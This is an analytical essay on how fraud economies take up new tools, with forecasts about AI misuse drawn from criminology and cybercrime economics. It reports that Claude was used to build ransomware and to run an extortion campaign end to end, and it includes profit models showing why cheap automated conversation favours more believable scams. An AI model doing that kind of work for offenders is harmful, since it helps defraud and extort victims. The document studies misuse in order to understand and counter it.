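# How Established Fraud Economies Adopt New Technologies, and What This Implies for Forecasts of AI Misuse

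## Three fraud economies and the claims made about AI

A fraud economy is a lasting population of offenders with its own suppliers, training, customs and ways of moving money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts victims' complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts 2025 losses at $20.9 billion and attributes almost 85 per cent of them to online fraud. Three fraud economies have existed long enough to show how offenders take up new technology: advance-fee fraud in West Africa, the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, and ransomware. All three existed before fluent chatbots became widely available in late 2022, and had already adopted earlier tools such as messaging apps and cryptocurrency. Their history is therefore evidence about AI misuse that does not depend on guesses about AI.

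### The three economies

In advance-fee fraud, the victim pays up front to release a larger sum, such as an inheritance, that never arrives. West African offenders now also run romance scams, fake cryptocurrency investments and business email compromise (BEC), in which the offender poses as an executive or supplier and persuades a company's finance staff to pay into the wrong account. They mostly work in loose networks, learn from mentors and peers, and rely on money mules, people who pass stolen funds through their own bank accounts. The sums can be large. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) describes an attempt in Senegal to divert $7.9 million from a petroleum company, which failed because the authorities froze the destination account.

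The size of this economy is hard to measure. INTERPOL calls West Africa the continent's most active region for BEC, yet it also publishes figures from the security firm TrendAI that trace 70 per cent of African BEC detections to South Africa and 29 per cent to Nigeria. Reported cybercrime losses across Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, but many victims of West African offenders live in Europe and North America. The FBI counted $3.05 billion in BEC losses in 2025 and $156 million from advance-fee fraud proper, but neither figure shows how much was lost to West African offenders.

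Scam compounds are guarded workplaces, many of them in Cambodia and Myanmar, where staff contact strangers through text messages, social media and dating apps and draw them into fake investments. Syndicates of mostly Chinese origin dominate the business, according to DVB's *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific* (2026). Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that some staff are willing and others trafficked. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) describes fake job adverts that lure people into compounds, where they are forced to defraud others. The syndicates also trade services such as money laundering and data harvesting. Delphine Schantz, UNODC's regional representative, said their operating model "looks like corporate franchising".

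That remark comes from *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026), which also reports UNODC's newest estimate, that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. UNODC's estimate for 2023 was $18 billion to $37 billion, but it covered only East and Southeast Asia, so some of the apparent growth may come from the wider area. The 2025 figure also includes scams from any source and excludes victims elsewhere, such as the Americans who reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud that year. The UN human rights office's estimates, cited by Lucente (2026) in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, come closer to the compounds' own income: more than $43.8 billion a year in the Mekong region, out of about $64 billion worldwide. The office also estimates that there are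 at least 300,000 workers.

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many groups now also steal copies of the data and threaten to publish them, which is called double extortion. The two main parties in the business are operators, who write and maintain the software, and affiliates, who rent it, break into networks and share the proceeds. The victims are mostly organizations, and the ten variants most often reported to the FBI in 2025 most affected manufacturing, healthcare and government. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints that year, with reported losses of $32.3 million, a total it calls "artificially low". The total normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside repair, and some victims don't report any losses.

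These economies differ in skill, capital and organization, which probably most affect how a new tool spreads. West African fraud takes little money and modest technical skill, and people learn methods from others they know. A compound has capital and a chain of command, so one manager can decide that hundreds of workers will use a program. Ransomware demands the most technical skill, but groups can copy methods that are profitable for their rivals, and affiliates can rent tools they cannot build. If a technology spread at the same pace in all three economies, the cause would probably be something about the technology, whereas rapid adoption in one and little in another would suggest that organization made the difference.

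The three fraud economies overlap geographically. In INTERPOL's survey, 72 per cent of African countries reported scam centres on their territory (including the 14 per cent that answered "slightly present"), and Lucente cites research that found Asian-led scam operations in Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. The three are better compared as ways of organizing crime than as regions.

### Diffusion, adoption and uplift

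Diffusion is the spread of a new practice through a population. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) applies the standard account of it, by the sociologist Everett Rogers, to cybercrime. In Rogers's account, a person learns of an innovation, forms an opinion of it, often with help from peers, decides whether to adopt it, starts using it, and then keeps, adapts or drops it. The share of people using it usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Rogers divided the population along that curve into innovators (the first 2.5 per cent), early adopters (the next 13.5), an early majority (34), a late majority (34) and laggards (the last 16). The percentages are only a rough guide, and the curve can take months or decades to complete.

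Rogers's theory was developed in fields such as agriculture and public health, where officials want people to adopt innovations faster. Police and technology companies want to slow adoption among offenders. Offenders also swindle one another with useless products, and anyone who finds a profitable trick has a reason to keep it secret. Dupont and colleagues call the forces that slow adoption "change retardants" and argue that criminology has to add them to the theory.

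Adoption means routine use of a tool in real offences, as opposed to talking about it or trying it once. Two official figures for 2025 do not measure adoption in this sense. INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes in Africa, while the FBI found AI-related information in 22,364 of roughly a million complaints, or 2.2 per cent. The African figure adds together two survey answers, 47 per cent for "occasionally" and 8 per cent for "frequently", so it looks more like a share of respondents who see AI in their cases than a share of crimes. The American figure depends on victims noticing the AI and mentioning it, and the FBI thinks that many do not.

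The FBI's breakdown by type of crime is somewhat more useful. AI came up in 6 per cent of investment fraud complaints, 2.7 per cent of romance scam complaints, 0.5 per cent of BEC complaints and 0.4 per cent of ransomware complaints. This order would appear if AI had spread first among offenders who spend a long time talking to their victims, but also if people who had seen a fake celebrity video were more likely to mention AI than companies whose files had been locked.

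Uplift is the increase in what an offender can achieve with AI, compared with the best tools available without it. A novice who gets a passable phishing email from a chatbot has gained little if a ready-made template would have worked as well. Someone who builds working malware with AI has gained less than it seems if similar malware was already for rent. Adoption can therefore be wide while uplift stays small. Lucente finds no systematic, comparable evidence on how widely criminals use AI or on how much uplift it gives them.

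### Four kinds of offender

A tool that transforms one offender's work may do nothing for another's, so this section distinguishes four kinds of offender. The unskilled individual has no staff or capital and relies on tools and instructions made by others. A loose network consists of acquaintances who share methods, contacts and jobs without a common employer, as in much West African fraud. A managed operation has divided roles, managers, capital and its own means of laundering money, and the compounds are the clearest example. The specialist supplier sells tools, access or labour to other offenders and may never deal with a victim.

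Lusthaus concludes in *How Does the Business of Cybercrime Work?* that suppliers are common because few offenders are skilled in every part of the business, and it pays them better to master one trade and buy in the rest. Lusthaus, a sociologist at Oxford, spent seven years interviewing almost 250 law enforcement agents, security professionals and former cybercriminals. A single piece of malware may need a project lead, a couple of programmers and a salesman, and the buyer may then need another team to use it. Cashing out, or turning stolen value into money an offender can spend, is a separate and much less technical trade.

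The four kinds are roles, and one group can fill several. A ransomware operator, for example, manages staff and also supplies affiliates. A skilled intruder who works alone fits none of the roles neatly, but usually depends on others for access or laundering, and so is closest to the loose network. New technology often reaches unskilled individuals as somebody else's product, so whether AI helps them may depend on what it does for suppliers.

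### Four claims about AI

Dupont and colleagues, themselves criminologists, complain that research on AI safety has hardly drawn on criminology. The International AI Safety Report, a review of AI risks by a large group of experts, has 1,366 references, none of them to a criminology article. They attribute this to the "relative disengagement" of criminologists. Much of the public argument has instead come from AI companies, police forces and security firms, and it contains several claims that support different conclusions.

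One claim is that AI lets unskilled people commit skilled crimes. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), Anthropic's account of how criminals had used its Claude models, states that "AI has lowered the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime." Anthropic's example is people with few technical skills who develop ransomware, which would once have required years of training. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller of AI-generated ransomware, which suggests that the lowered barriers may let people enter the trade as suppliers as well as attackers. The claim gains support if growing numbers of people with no technical record complete profitable offences that they could not have completed with rented tools. It loses support if novices make many more attempts but succeed no more often.

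Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, has instead described AI as helping people who are already capable do more. He was speaking about an extortion campaign that hit at least 17 organizations within a month. Klein said a sophisticated actor would once have needed a team for work that now "a single individual can conduct, with the assistance of agentic systems", meaning AI that carries out long tasks largely by itself. OODA Loop reproduces the remark from an interview with The Verge.

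Novices and experts can both gain from AI, but the disagreement is over who gains more. Settling it requires comparing novices and experts, each with and without AI. If AI widens the gap between them, Klein's view is right, and if it narrows the gap, the lowered barriers matter more. Individual cases cannot settle the question because they lack a comparable offender who did the same job without AI.

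A bolder claim about large operations is that AI replaces labour. Neal Jetton, the director of INTERPOL's cybercrime unit, said in August 2026 that "AI is automating every stage of a cyberattack". He was not discussing staffing, but if AI is automating every stage of fraud too, a compound should need fewer people. The FBI already describes investment scammers who use AI to generate thousands of conversations, each different to its recipient. The claim would be supported if compounds recruited fewer people while their takings held steady or rose. Continued hiring alongside heavy use of AI would count against it, and there is some sign of that. Koroleva reports that UNODC found advertisements linked to the industry that sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and six other languages, although one would expect AI to replace language skills first. These recruits may be needed for live calls,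 though, and managers who can force people to work have less reason to cut staff.

Sceptics argue that AI changes little because it does not relieve the bottleneck, the step in an offence that limits total output. If a network can launder only ten payments a week, writing to twice as many victims will not double its income. One sceptic is a forum member, apparently a malware writer, to whom Dupont and colleagues give the pseudonym BlackoutX. In April 2025 BlackoutX wrote that "good malware still requires advanced technical knowledge", but admitted the same day that they might just be protecting their job. The argument that technical skill is the bottleneck has held up poorly. Four months later, Anthropic disclosed the extortion campaign that Klein described, in which Claude had carried out the operation from end to end. Bottlenecks such as cashing out, or finding partners who will not cheat,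 are harder to remove with better software.

The sceptics would be right if AI use spread while completed thefts and proceeds stayed level, and wrong if offenders who took up AI earned more with no change in how they laundered money. Lucente relays an INTERPOL assessment that AI-enhanced fraud is substantially more profitable than the traditional kind. This does not prove the sceptics wrong, because the richest operations are also the most likely to buy new tools, and a simple comparison of profits cannot separate what AI earned for them from what they would have earned anyway.

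## When a new tool pays for an offender

An offender has to spend time, and often money, on a new tool before it earns anything. Whether the tool spreads through a fraud economy depends at first on what offenders believe it will do for them, and later on how much it adds to their profits. Rogers's theory of diffusion is mainly about those beliefs, and cybercrime economists have worked out much of the profit calculation.

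### What speeds up adoption

Rogers's five stages, from hearing of an innovation to keeping or dropping it, describe one person's decision. Rogers used five attributes to explain why some innovations spread faster than others, and Dupont and colleagues apply them to crime. Relative advantage is the benefit of the innovation over whatever people use now. Compatibility is how well it fits their needs and values. Trialability is how easily they can experiment with it before committing, and observability is how easily they can see what it does for others. Complexity is how hard the innovation is to understand and use, and it is the only one of the five that slows adoption. All five depend on how potential users perceive the innovation, so a useless tool with impressive advertising can spread for a while. Innovations also tend to spread faster when users can alter them for their own purposes,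 which Rogers called re-invention.

A chatbot does well on most of this list. A fraudster can try one in an afternoon, needs little training, and can use it for almost any task that involves writing. It does worse on observability, because offenders hide profitable methods. That probably matters most after the innovators have finished experimenting, when, in Rogers's account, the majority looks to the early adopters, whose opinions their peers respect. On a criminal forum, the respected member who recommends a tool may be its seller, or a security firm's analyst using a false identity.

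Dupont and colleagues argue that distrust, secrecy and deliberate disruption hinder the spread of new technology among offenders. Buyers suspect that a criminal AI service is a police trap, or that its seller has built in a back door to steal their takings. Because offenders keep secrets, newcomers learn mainly what everybody already knows. The police and security companies can make a method worthless soon after offenders learn it. Dupont and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that the police could go further by discrediting well-known vendors or flooding markets with bogus AI tools until buyers trust none of them.

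But distrust has not stopped cybercriminals from building large organizations. According to Lusthaus (2025), many work in groups that resemble firms, such as DarkSide and REvil, the gangs behind the 2021 ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya. Members of such a group can watch a colleague use a tool and see what it earns, so they depend less on the word of strangers. A new tool may therefore spread faster within these groups than among people who know each other only from forums.

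### Cybercrime as a small business

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. Its framework has six parts: the preconditions that make a crime possible, the barriers to entering the trade, the ways the trade can grow, the bottlenecks that hold growth back, the reasons defenders are ineffective, and the saturation that eventually limits growth.

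Unlike most founders of technology companies, cybercriminals have no outside finance. The team explains on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares. Its profits have to pay its members and fund whatever it tries next, which the team compares to running a start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A tool that offenders can rent by the month suits such a business better than one that takes a year to develop.

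The team uses ransomware as its example of a crime with the capacity to grow, and the history of ransomware shows how the six parts fit together. The preconditions were plentiful insecure computers and cryptocurrency, which let victims pay strangers abroad. An early barrier was that many victims could not work out how to buy Bitcoin or open a payment page on Tor, a network that hides where a website is. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) describes how gangs responded with customer service and, for a time, a service that opened Tor pages in an ordinary browser.

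Ransomware gangs grew by renting out their software and by attacking companies instead of individuals. Affiliates still had to break in, collect the ransom and launder it, and any of these steps could limit growth. Defenders were weak partly because so many neglected the basics. The British government said in 2011 that at least 80 per cent of successful attacks exploited weaknesses that simple good practice would have avoided. As victims with backups became able to refuse payment, the market risked saturation, which gangs delayed with double extortion. Several of these changes were in service or in the choice of victim, and none needed a technical breakthrough.

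Ransomware is also one of the few criminal schemes that succeeded. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes an underground economy in which offenders constantly test new schemes. Most fail, while the few that earn well attract competitors until the tools for them become a commodity. Anyone who studies only the successes will therefore overestimate how quickly and cleverly criminals adopt technology.

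### How much technical novelty crime needs

Collier and Clayton argue that most cybercrime needs very little sophistication. Their first example is a 17-year-old schoolboy in Lincolnshire who in April 2020 set up a fake version of Love2shop, a website that sells gift vouchers, and bought Google adverts to place it above the real one in search results. He made £6,000 in a week. Police later found 12,000 credit card numbers on his computer, and 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000. Collier and Clayton call the fraud "pretty run-of-the-mill" because imitating a website is easy and buying adverts is normal business practice, although the police and the judge called it sophisticated.

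Almost everyone involved in a cybercrime has a reason to exaggerate how clever it was. Offenders want to impress their peers. A company that has lost its customers' data may face lawsuits and fines, and would rather blame a brilliant attacker than its own defences. Its IT department can cite the attack when asking for a bigger budget. The police can use the attacker's supposed skill to excuse a failure to catch anyone, or to take more credit for an arrest, and security firms have products to sell. When hackers broke into TalkTalk, a British internet provider, in 2015, the company said that criminals' attacks were becoming more sophisticated. The hackers were teenagers using a method that had existed since before they were born, and the regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000 for neglecting basic security. All these groups now have the same reasons to call an attack AI-powered, so the label is weak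 evidence of adoption unless it comes with details of what the AI did.

Collier and Clayton attribute most of the direct, serious harm to people they call entrepreneurs, who put together tools and services that others have built. They succeed more through marketing, persistence and a good business model than through technical skill. One such tool, the phishing kit (a ready-made package for collecting people's passwords), had barely changed in 15 years when Collier and Clayton wrote. One skilled person can also make offending easier for everybody else, as happened when the source code of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices, appeared on the site HackForums. Help with coding is therefore less useful to the average offender than it sounds, because somebody else has usually written the code already.

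Collier and Clayton argued, before there were capable AI agents, that criminals rarely invent new kinds of attack because the research takes money, time and a supportive team. AI may reduce the need for all three. In 2025 Claude carried out an extortion campaign from end to end, which showed that AI could already do skilled work for an offender, but not that it could invent new methods. The argument probably holds up better for fraud, which has seldom depended on new kinds of attack.

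### The profit from one campaign

Whether a tool pays depends on which cost it reduces. The profit from a fraud that starts with mass emails is roughly:

profit = N(r·s·v·k − m − r·h)

N is the number of people the offender contacts, r the share who reply, s the share of repliers who pay, and v the average payment. The offender keeps a share k of the payments after laundering, and spends m on each message and h on handling each reply.

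Suppose, for illustration, that an offender emails 100,000 people, that 0.5 per cent reply, and that 1 per cent of those who reply pay $4,000 each. Laundering takes half the money, each message costs a tenth of a cent to send, and handling each reply takes $20 of labour. The 500 replies produce five paying victims and $20,000, of which the offender keeps $10,000. Sending the messages costs $100 and handling the replies costs $10,000, so the campaign loses $100. The table shows what happens if one input changes and the others stay the same.

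| Change | Money kept | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,100 | −$100 |
| Messages become free | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Twice as many people reply | $20,000 | $20,100 | −$100 |
| Offender keeps 60 per cent after laundering | $12,000 | $10,100 | $1,900 |
| Handling a reply costs 80 per cent less | $10,000 | $2,100 | $7,900 |

Making messages free gains the offender only $100, because they were almost free already. Doubling the number of replies gains nothing, because the average reply costs as much to handle as it brings in. Cheaper handling turns the loss into a profit of $7,900.

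In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) made the same point without the arithmetic. They wrote that computer science students everywhere were testing whether ChatGPT could write more persuasive phishing emails. They thought this missed the real risk, because the limit on scams was the labour of persuading people who had already replied.

### Why the emails mention Nigeria

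The time and effort that conversation takes may also explain why advance-fee fraud emails kept telling absurd stories about West African fortunes for years after those stories had become a standing joke. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that the absurdity was useful to the scammers.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, starts from the fact that offenders waste effort on people who never pay. If every attempt costs C and every success brings a net gain of G, attacking everyone is profitable only when the share of people who would pay, d, meets this condition:

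d > C/(G + C)

In the example above, an attempt is a conversation with someone who has replied. Each conversation costs $20, and a success brings in $2,000 after laundering, so more than 1 in 100 repliers must pay for the conversations to be worthwhile. The example assumes exactly 1 in 100, so they only break even.

A believable story would draw more replies, including some from people who would eventually pay. But many of the others would grow suspicious halfway through, after the offender had spent hours on them. The absurd story makes these people delete the email at once, leaving the most gullible recipients to reply. Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* quotes Herley's conclusion that a less outlandish email "would yield lower overall profit".

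Suppose, in the same example, that a believable story doubles the number of replies to 1,000 but only 0.6 per cent of those who reply send money. The offender gains a sixth victim, worth $2,000 after laundering, but spends another $10,000 on conversations. The loss grows from $100 to $8,100.

The problem gets worse as payers become rarer. Herley calculates that a tenfold fall in their density can cut the number of victims an offender finds a thousandfold, because the offender has to concentrate on people who look almost certain to pay. Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* describes a case where one person in 100,000 would pay and the offender needs one attempt in ten to succeed. With Herley's illustrative selection method, the offender can profitably pursue fewer than 1 per cent of the people who would pay. Better selection would help, but offenders learn to recognize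 likely payers through experience with many victims. Established fraudsters therefore have an advantage over newcomers that a chatbot alone may not remove.

Herley's explanation is persuasive as economics, but it comes from a model. Senders may instead have kept the Nigerian story because they copied it from one another, and the emails would look the same either way.

### What cheap conversation changes

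Automated conversation gives offenders less reason to put sceptical people off. If handling a reply costs $4 instead of $20, the offender breaks even when 1 replier in 500 pays, rather than 1 in 100. At $4, the believable and the absurd story in the example each earn $7,900. At $1, the believable story earns $10,900 and the absurd one $9,400. Offenders who can hold conversations that cheaply should therefore switch to stories that fool more people.

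Schneier and Raghavan predicted in April 2023 that a single scammer with a laptop would run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, in any language, and find far more victims than would ever believe in a Nigerian prince. Manish Goregaokar makes a similar argument in a Complex Systems podcast interview, *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*. Many people have felt safe because they know they are too smart for the Nigerian prince scam, and Goregaokar expects that assumption to fail as elaborate cons become cheaper.

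The chatbot need not be as persuasive as a person. At $4 a reply, the original campaign would still break even if the share of repliers who paid fell from 1 per cent to 0.21 per cent. A fraudster might therefore adopt a fairly poor chatbot, and anyone who judged it only against a skilled con artist would underestimate how fast it could spread.

These gains shrink if many offenders adopt the same tool. People who receive more approaches may become warier. If the reply rate in the $4 campaign fell by half, the profit would fall from $7,900 to $3,900. The saving also depends on how much time or money the offender already spends on conversation. A fraudster who answers every message personally could save a lot of time. A compound that uses forced labour may save less, though it still has to house, feed and guard its workers.

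### Why speeding up one step may change little

Offenders also have a limited number of working hours. If AI makes a share f of the work g times as fast, total output rises by this factor, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law:

1/((1 − f) + f/g)

If AI makes a fraction f of a one-hour job g times as fast, the job takes 1 − f + f/g hours. If coding makes up 10 per cent of the work, even instant coding would only cut the job from 60 minutes to 54 and raise output by 11 per cent. If conversation makes up 80 per cent of the work and AI makes it five times as fast, the job takes less than 22 minutes and output rises to about 2.8 times its old level.

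These shares are also illustrative and differ from one crime to another, but a small share for coding is plausible for many crimes. *Crime is boring* describes an industrialized trade in which much of the work is tedious maintenance that offenders pass on to poorly paid contractors. AI might speed up some of that work too, in which case f would be larger than coding's share alone.

The formula assumes that offenders can spend the time they save on the remaining steps, but often they can't because somebody else performs those steps. Herley's example is stolen bank passwords. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs a money mule to pass the funds on by a method that banks can't reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice before transfers begin to bounce. Thieves could steal passwords in bulk, but the supply of mules limited how much money they could take out. Herley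 thinks this explains reports that stolen credentials sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

When victims pay directly in cryptocurrency, mules no longer limit the offender, because no bank can reverse the payment. The offender may still need help cashing out.

The formula also fails for people who cannot perform one of the steps at all. Someone who can't program may never start an offence that requires it, even if the coding would take only a small share of an expert's time. AI that writes the code could raise that person's output from zero. If they could have rented a kit that met the same need, the uplift from AI may be only a lower price or less risk of being cheated by the seller.

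## West African advance-fee fraud: learning from mentors and peers

*Causes, Consequences and Control of Online Advance Fee Fraud in Ilorin Metropolis* (Ajibade, 2025) traces advance-fee fraud to the 18th-century "Spanish prisoner" scam, which promised victims hidden wealth. In 1949 the American consulate in Nigeria remarked on the manipulative skills of local schoolboys, and early Nigerian fraudsters wrote letters offering nonexistent diamonds and gold. Later fraudsters have moved to email, social media and AI-generated video. Most learned the trade from people they knew, which helps explain why some methods spread through West Africa faster than others.

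### From posted letters to AI-made video

Nigerians call advance-fee fraud "419", after the section of the Criminal Code that forbids it. In the 1980s and 1990s, Nigerian fraudsters sent forged documents abroad by post and fax. Falling oil prices had left many graduates without work, and some joined "business centres", where a "chairman" rented an office, hired secretaries and recruited juniors to contact victims. A junior could therefore start only after someone had paid for the office and staff.

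Email let fraudsters work without an office. Internet cafés became popular in Nigerian cities in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to *Yahoo Boys, a persistent menace* by Kankaala (2026), a researcher at the security firm F-Secure. Kankaala writes that people called the fraudsters "Yahoo Boys" because they used Yahoo! accounts. The name now covers a loose criminal culture that includes women and has its own slang and influencers. The emails told almost the same story as before, promising the recipient an inheritance or some other fortune in return for a payment or bank details. But one person at a café computer could now write to more people than a business centre could reach by post.

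As email filters improved, Yahoo Boys moved to social media, messaging apps and dating sites. This changed the offence more than email had. A romance fraudster builds a relationship with each victim instead of offering a fortune to thousands of strangers, then asks for money for a medical crisis or a failing business. The victim still pays in advance for something that never arrives, such as a visit or a shared future. *Examining fifty cases of convicted online romance fraud offenders* (Soares and Lazarus, 2024) covers 50 men whom Nigerian courts convicted in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 31 used Facebook, alone or with Instagram, and only five relied on email. Older media can still be enough, though. Fortune (2025) describes a Nigerian fraudster who deceived six women by email and text message alone.

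Business email compromise (BEC) shifted the target from individuals to companies. The offender exploits the trust that a company already has in its supplier, and so does not need to build a relationship first. Sextortion replaces the promise with a threat to publish an intimate picture, which the offender has obtained or faked. Kankaala found shared sextortion scripts that demanded between $50 and $500, sums that a young victim might be able to pay. The false identity and ready-made script come from romance fraud. By 2025, both BEC and sextortion were among the most reported cyberthreats in Africa (INTERPOL, 2025).

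Most recently, offenders have begun to use AI to generate their fake personas' photographs, voices and moving faces. Romance fraudsters commonly avoided video chats, which could expose them. Face-swapping software removes that obstacle, and the rest of the offence need not change. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, in *Ghanaian National Extradited to U.S. to Face Accusations of Using Romance Fraud* (2026), alleges that Frederick Kumi helped to lead a network that used AI-driven video to pose as women. The network allegedly told victims stories about inheritances of gold or diamonds, treasures that Nigerian letter writers had also offered in the 1940s.

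Each new medium made victims cheaper to reach or easier to convince, but none moved the money from victims to offenders. For that, offenders still need accounts that victims will pay into and people who will pass the money on, although some now also use cryptocurrency.

### How offenders learn

*A crime script perspective on mapping the entry, continuation, and exit pathways* (Abubakari, Lazarus and Oseh-Ovarah, 2026) is based on interviews with ten active and five former romance fraudsters in Ghana. A newcomer usually begins by telling a relative, friend or neighbour who is already a fraudster that he wants to join. He runs errands and looks after the mentor's inboxes. The mentor then creates a fake profile for him, asks him to make another, checks it and shows him where to look for victims. One man's elder brother bought him a laptop and taught him to use it. Later, the newcomer takes difficult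 conversations back to his mentor, whom one interviewee called his "father".

The Nigerian convicts in Soares and Lazarus's study learned in much the same way. Of the 50 men, 40 learned from friends and two from brothers. Two more taught themselves by browsing the internet, one learned from a Telegram group and one attended a training academy. The files had no information on how the other four learned.

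Much of what a mentor passes on already exists in writing. Yahoo Boys call a message template a "format", and anyone can copy one into a chat. Kankaala found a shared Google Drive full of them. MacAndrew (2026), in *The Yahoo Boys*, calls this a "largely open-source criminal culture". Formats don't cover how to choose a victim or when to ask for money, so mentors remain useful to beginners. Offenders also experiment. Two of the Ghanaian interviewees had little success with their first profiles and got serious replies only after they posed as a US Army general.

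Some newcomers train in "hustle kingdoms", covert academies that often occupy ordinary houses in Nigerian and Ghanaian cities. Training lasts one to six months. The African Mirror describes a hierarchy under a "chairman", the title used in the old business centres, and a curriculum of hacking, romance fraud and BEC. Trainees pay nothing at first, but the chairman later takes a percentage of their earnings, so they start out in something like debt. According to ADF Magazine, chairmen also make trainees swear oaths and tell them that leaving would bring spiritual harm to them and their families.

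It is unclear how many offenders go through these academies. *Pathways, pressure, and profit* (2025), which describes itself as the first empirical study of the subject, relies on field notes and the case files of one academy whose proprietor and students were all convicted. The head of Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC) has said that academies recruit children from primary schools, but Global Voices, which quotes the statement, gives no figures. Only one of the 50 convicts had attended an academy, so friends are probably a much more common route into fraud.

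Foreign employers may also bring in new methods. In December 2024 the EFCC arrested 792 people in a building in Lagos, including 148 Chinese and 40 Filipinos. Global Voices reports that the foreigners had trained Nigerians to start romance and investment scams.

### Why cheap techniques travel fastest

Learning from friends works well for techniques that cost little and are easy to demonstrate. A mentor can show a beginner a new format on a phone, and the beginner can try it the same day. The beginner can also see whether the mentor is making money, which is hard to tell on a forum. Mentors who take a share of their trainees' earnings have a reason to teach whatever earns money soonest.

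A technique that takes a year of study or a large upfront payment is likely to reach these offenders late, unless somebody turns it into a cheap app. Most beginners have no capital, and a chairman who charges no fee has to pay for training until the trainees earn something. A loose network also has no manager who can buy a system and order everyone to use it.

Contacts are also difficult to pass on. One interviewee relied on people in Britain, Canada and Germany to do "pick-up", which means receiving victims' money and sending it to Ghana. Thousands of people can use the same format, but a contact abroad can handle only a limited amount of money, and each additional user makes arrest more likely. Experienced offenders therefore have good reason not to share their contacts.

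This arrangement affects who would gain from a chatbot. Some successful offenders already leave the work to "boys" whom they have trained and pay a percentage. Such a leader spends little on conversations until a victim pays, and much of the time saved by a chatbot would therefore be the apprentices' time. A leader could still gain by running more conversations or by keeping the apprentices' share.

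Offenders also adopt practices that do not work. Some experienced fraudsters in Ghana pay spiritual specialists for rituals meant to make victims send money and keep the police away. A former offender told Abubakari and colleagues that these specialists "are also scamming the scammers". Few newer recruits used the rituals, perhaps because they cost money.

### What convictions leave out

*Love, lies, and larceny* (Soares, Lazarus and Button, 2025), the largest of these studies of convicted offenders, examined 100 case files from EFCC prosecutions. Most of the offenders were male university students or graduates aged 18 to 28. Romance fraud made up 80 per cent of the crimes, although many offenders had also committed other crimes, such as cryptocurrency investment fraud and hacking. Ninety-six per cent were the main perpetrators, 2 per cent were money mules or accomplices, and 2 per cent were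 both.

The sums in such cases are often small. The 50 men in the earlier study had created 128 fake profiles and email accounts, but their victims lost $31,488 in total, about $630 per offender. EFCC (2025) reports that a Lagos court sentenced one man to a month in prison or a fine for a fraud that had earned him $200. In another EFCC case, a man who confessed to gaining $1,500 was sentenced to three months or a fine. Defendants who plead guilty have a reason to admit to as little as possible, so the true sums may be larger.

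Even so, the most successful offenders take far more than these men did. American prosecutors accuse the Kumi network of taking more than $8 million from over 80 elderly people, more than 250 times what the 50 convicts took between them. Conviction files cannot show how many offenders work on that scale, or whether those who do take up new tools before everyone else. If careless beginners are easier to catch, the files will also make the trade look younger, poorer and less skilled than it is.

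Soares and Lazarus found no evidence that their 50 offenders in Nigeria had collaborated. In Ghana, most of the people Abubakari and colleagues interviewed worked in groups and thought that working alone paid less. Offenders in the two countries may work differently, or the Nigerian police may mostly catch people who work alone. The Ghanaian sample is biased toward people who work in groups, because leaders of fraud networks introduced the researchers to many of the active offenders.

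Abubakari and colleagues also examined eight American court cases with links to Ghana, five of which included charges of conspiracy to launder money. American police can arrest a launderer in the United States more easily than a fraudster in Ghana. American convictions therefore more often concern people who move the money, while Nigerian ones mostly concern people who talk to victims. Whoever connects the two groups may be missing from both sets of convictions.

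Convictions also give a misleading picture of the victims. More than half of the 50 cases involved Americans, but in a survey of 1,034 staff and students at Nigerian universities, 65.4 per cent said they had been victims of cybercrime, most often bank or payment card fraud (Auwal and Lazarus, 2025, *Experiences of local victims of Yahoo Boys' socio-economic cybercrimes in Nigeria*). Only 38.7 per cent of those victims had told the authorities.

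### Business email compromise: new targets and bigger payments

A business email compromise (BEC) fraud usually targets a company that pays large invoices. The offender finds out which suppliers the company pays and who approves the payments, then breaks into an email account at the company or a supplier, or sets up an address that looks almost the same as a real one. When a payment is due, the offender sends new bank details. The company pays a genuine bill into the wrong account, and accomplices move the money on before anyone notices.

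Business email compromise (BEC) accounted for 10 per cent of the cybercrime cases in INTERPOL's survey of African countries for 2025, but it caused the most financial damage, according to Semafor's *AI boosting cybercrime in Africa, warns Interpol* (2026). *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Cybercrime* (Nwafor, 2025) cites similar figures from Microsoft, in which BEC made up only 2 per cent of the threats observed in Africa but was the outcome of 21 per cent of successful breaches. These figures describe attacks on African victims, whoever carried them out, but they help explain why a fraudster would want to move into BEC.

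Some of the people who did so were romance fraudsters. One of the eight American cases concerns Paul Iwuanyanwu, who manipulated email accounts to divert large sums from businesses. He also used fake online relationships to persuade people to send him money or open bank accounts for him. A court sentenced him to 30 months in prison. The case shows that one person can commit both kinds of fraud, but it doesn't show which kind he learned first.

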